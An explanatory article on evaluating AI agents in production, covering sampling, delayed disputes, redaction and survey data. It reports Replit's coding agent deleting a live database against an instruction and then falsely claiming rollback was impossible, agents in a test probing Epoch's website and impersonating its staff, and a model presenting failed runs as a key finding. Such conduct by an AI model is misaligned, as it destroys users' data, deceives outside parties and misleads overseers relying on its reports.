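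For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams whose agents serve real users. Every team that used a model judge also used human review. The judge rated its confidence in each of the agent's responses, and experts reviewed the low-confidence cases plus a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Without that sample, the teams would not know how often the high-confidence ratings were wrong.

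The airline should also sample whole conversations rather than individual turns. If a platform stores each turn as a separate trace and samples 5% of traces, a ten-turn conversation has a 40% chance of having at least one turn sampled, compared with 5% for a one-turn conversation. Long conversations would be overrepresented, and graders would see only fragments of them.

Even a good random sample can't show why the failure rate changed. If the airline introduces a new prompt in December and failures rise, the cause may be the prompt or the holiday crowds. An A/B test can distinguish between them because it randomly assigns customers to the old or new version during the same period. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1.5%, the airline would have to grade about 10,800 conversations with each version. If a judge does the grading, a new version that only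 sounds more confident may appear to win.

### Late results and missing evidence

Some failures are discovered only weeks later. One team in Pan and colleagues' study uses an agent to help clinicians obtain approval from insurers, and learns of mistakes through financial losses or delayed approvals. Coding agents are an exception, since developers can compile the code and run tests immediately.

Because some disputes arrive late, a new version of an agent can look better than the one it replaced. Suppose customers eventually dispute ten in every 1,000 conversations with the airline's agent, but only four of those disputes arrive within two weeks. A version released two weeks ago would show four disputes per 1,000, against ten for its predecessor, even if the two were equally bad. A fair comparison would use the old version's first two weeks. Staff also need the trace to be available when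 a dispute arrives. Langfuse keeps traces indefinitely unless the developer sets a limit, but a company that deletes them after 30 days for privacy reasons will have no trace to check if a dispute arrives on day 60.

Privacy also affects what a trace contains. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. Companies often redact such data by removing names, card numbers and similar details before storing a trace. If software replaces every card number with "REDACTED", a grader can't tell whether the airline refunded the card used to buy the ticket.

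A better method replaces each card number with a code computed from the number and a secret key. The same card always gets the same code, so the grader can check whether two card numbers match without seeing them. This doesn't work when the grader needs to know what the removed text said. For example, the airline may waive its rules after a death in the family. If the software removes the customer's mention of a funeral as personal information, the grader sees an unexplained refund outside the rules and reports a violation. Redaction removes the most from conversations in which customers had unusual and sensitive reasons for their requests, so these errors don't average out.

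The airline could run its checks before redaction and store only the verdicts. That protects the customer and gives the grader the full evidence, but nobody can later recheck a verdict or apply a new rule to old conversations.

### What companies say they do

Surveys give a rough idea of how many companies do any of this. The largest is LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, which received 1,340 responses between November 18 and December 2, 2025:

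| Practice | All respondents | Respondents with agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Some form of monitoring for agents | 89% | 94% |
| Traces that show individual steps and tool calls | 62% | 71.5% |
| Online evaluation | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation | 29.5% | 22.8% |

Just over half of all respondents (52.4%) ran offline evaluations. Human review was slightly more common than model judges, at 59.8% and 53.3%.

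Recording is therefore much more common than scoring. More than a fifth of respondents with agents in production did not evaluate them at all. LangChain sells LangSmith, so it benefits if readers conclude that everyone else already has tracing. The tracing figures are probably higher than they would be among companies in general, because the survey was open to the public, 63% of respondents worked in technology, and many mentioned building with LangChain's own tools. The gap between tracing and evaluation is harder to attribute to bias, since LangChain sells software for both, although the company could use the gap as a sales argument too.

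In a survey on trends for 2026 by Elastic, which also sells monitoring software, 85% of respondents planned to monitor their language model applications, but only 8% had finished setting this up. Another 36% were working on it. The 8% is compatible with LangChain's 89%, because LangChain counted "some form" of monitoring, while Elastic's figure covers only finished setups. Elastic also asked about language model applications generally, not just agents.

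Pan and colleagues had a smaller sample but asked more about methods. Between July 28 and October 29, 2025, they surveyed people who build agents, and they analysed the 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use. In their best-known result, 74% of respondents used human evaluation, 52% used model judges and 42% used rule-based checks. Only 31 people answered that question, so the 74% is 23 people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 86%. They write in the abstract that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose several methods, so the answers show only that 74% use it.

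The interviews show why teams rely so much on people to evaluate agents. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected outputs, and used A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring instead. Building a test set took some teams months of expert work, and one company's tasks rarely suited another. In many systems, human review is also a safeguard, because an expert approves the agent's proposed action before it is carried out. Of 60 survey respondents, 68% said their agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

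Staff approval makes live results harder to interpret. If staff approve every refund, a low rate of wrong refunds reflects both the agent's work and theirs, so it doesn't show how the agent would do alone. The airline can get a better idea of that by recording what the agent proposed and how often staff changed it, though staff who trust the agent may stop checking carefully.

Pan and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own professional networks. They studied deployed systems, so abandoned projects are missing. Their funders include Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP, which sell AI products and services to businesses. Some of the researchers work for IBM or for Intesa Sanpaolo, a bank that is also a funder. These companies presumably want agents to look successful, but the study's conclusion that reliability is the biggest development problem doesn't obviously serve that interest.

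### The database deletion at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it ran a database command that deleted the application's live records, which covered about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin posted screenshots of the conversation on X.

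The screenshots and the state of the database together showed that the instruction had been given, the command had run, and the records had been deleted. They also showed that the agent was wrong when it told Lemkin the deletion could not be rolled back, because he tried a rollback and recovered the data. Someone with only the conversation would have concluded that the loss was permanent.

Screenshots of the chat can't establish why the agent ran the command. When asked, the agent wrote that it had panicked, but this is weak evidence about the cause because a language model will produce a plausible explanation on demand. The scaffold may instead have shortened the session and dropped the instruction before the model chose the command. A full trace, including the exact input to that model call, could confirm or exclude this.

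Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones and working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. His posts did not describe Replit's earlier tests, so it is unclear whether those tests covered a request to stop making changes. The remedy concerns what the agent could reach, which a test can miss. A test on a disposable database can show that an agent sometimes ignores an instruction, but not that the same command would affect live data at a customer's company.

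Testing for the behaviour might not have been enough either. An agent with a failure rate of 0.3% could still pass a thousand trials without a failure, yet that rate would mean 3,000 deletions in a million sessions. Several teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed limit the damage by giving agents read-only access or checking the agents' changes in a sandbox first.

A single incident shows that a failure can happen and often suggests a fix. It doesn't show how often the failure happens, because nobody knows how many similar sessions ended without trouble or how many users had data deleted and did not post about it. Some victims never see a trace. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, from a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an incident report about three events in October 2026 in which agents in another organisation's test probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff. Epoch was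 not the user of those agents.

### Benchmark scores and real work

Epoch also tests whether models can do its own employees' jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published on November 17, reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. The six included the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

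The tasks came from real work and the graders applied a real employer's standard, but this was not online evaluation because Epoch set the tasks for the test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the previous round in October. Six models each received 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without help.

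Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with 65% each. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that the work met 65% of the rubric, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every such piece if a human had written it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, which a grader who read only the conclusions could easily have believed.

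The index is only a rough guide to which model suits a particular job, because a single score can hide different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall index score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. But on software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167.

Epoch has too few tasks to separate models with similar scores. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over October's 11 tasks would have a 95% margin of error of about 17 points. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the finding that no model is good enough partly reflects which tasks Epoch kept.

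The research firm SemiAnalysis tests models on a broader set of professional tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first despite its weakness in software engineering. Neither test measures which model handles the airline's refunds better. The airline would learn more by replaying a few hundred past requests against a test database and having its own staff grade both models.
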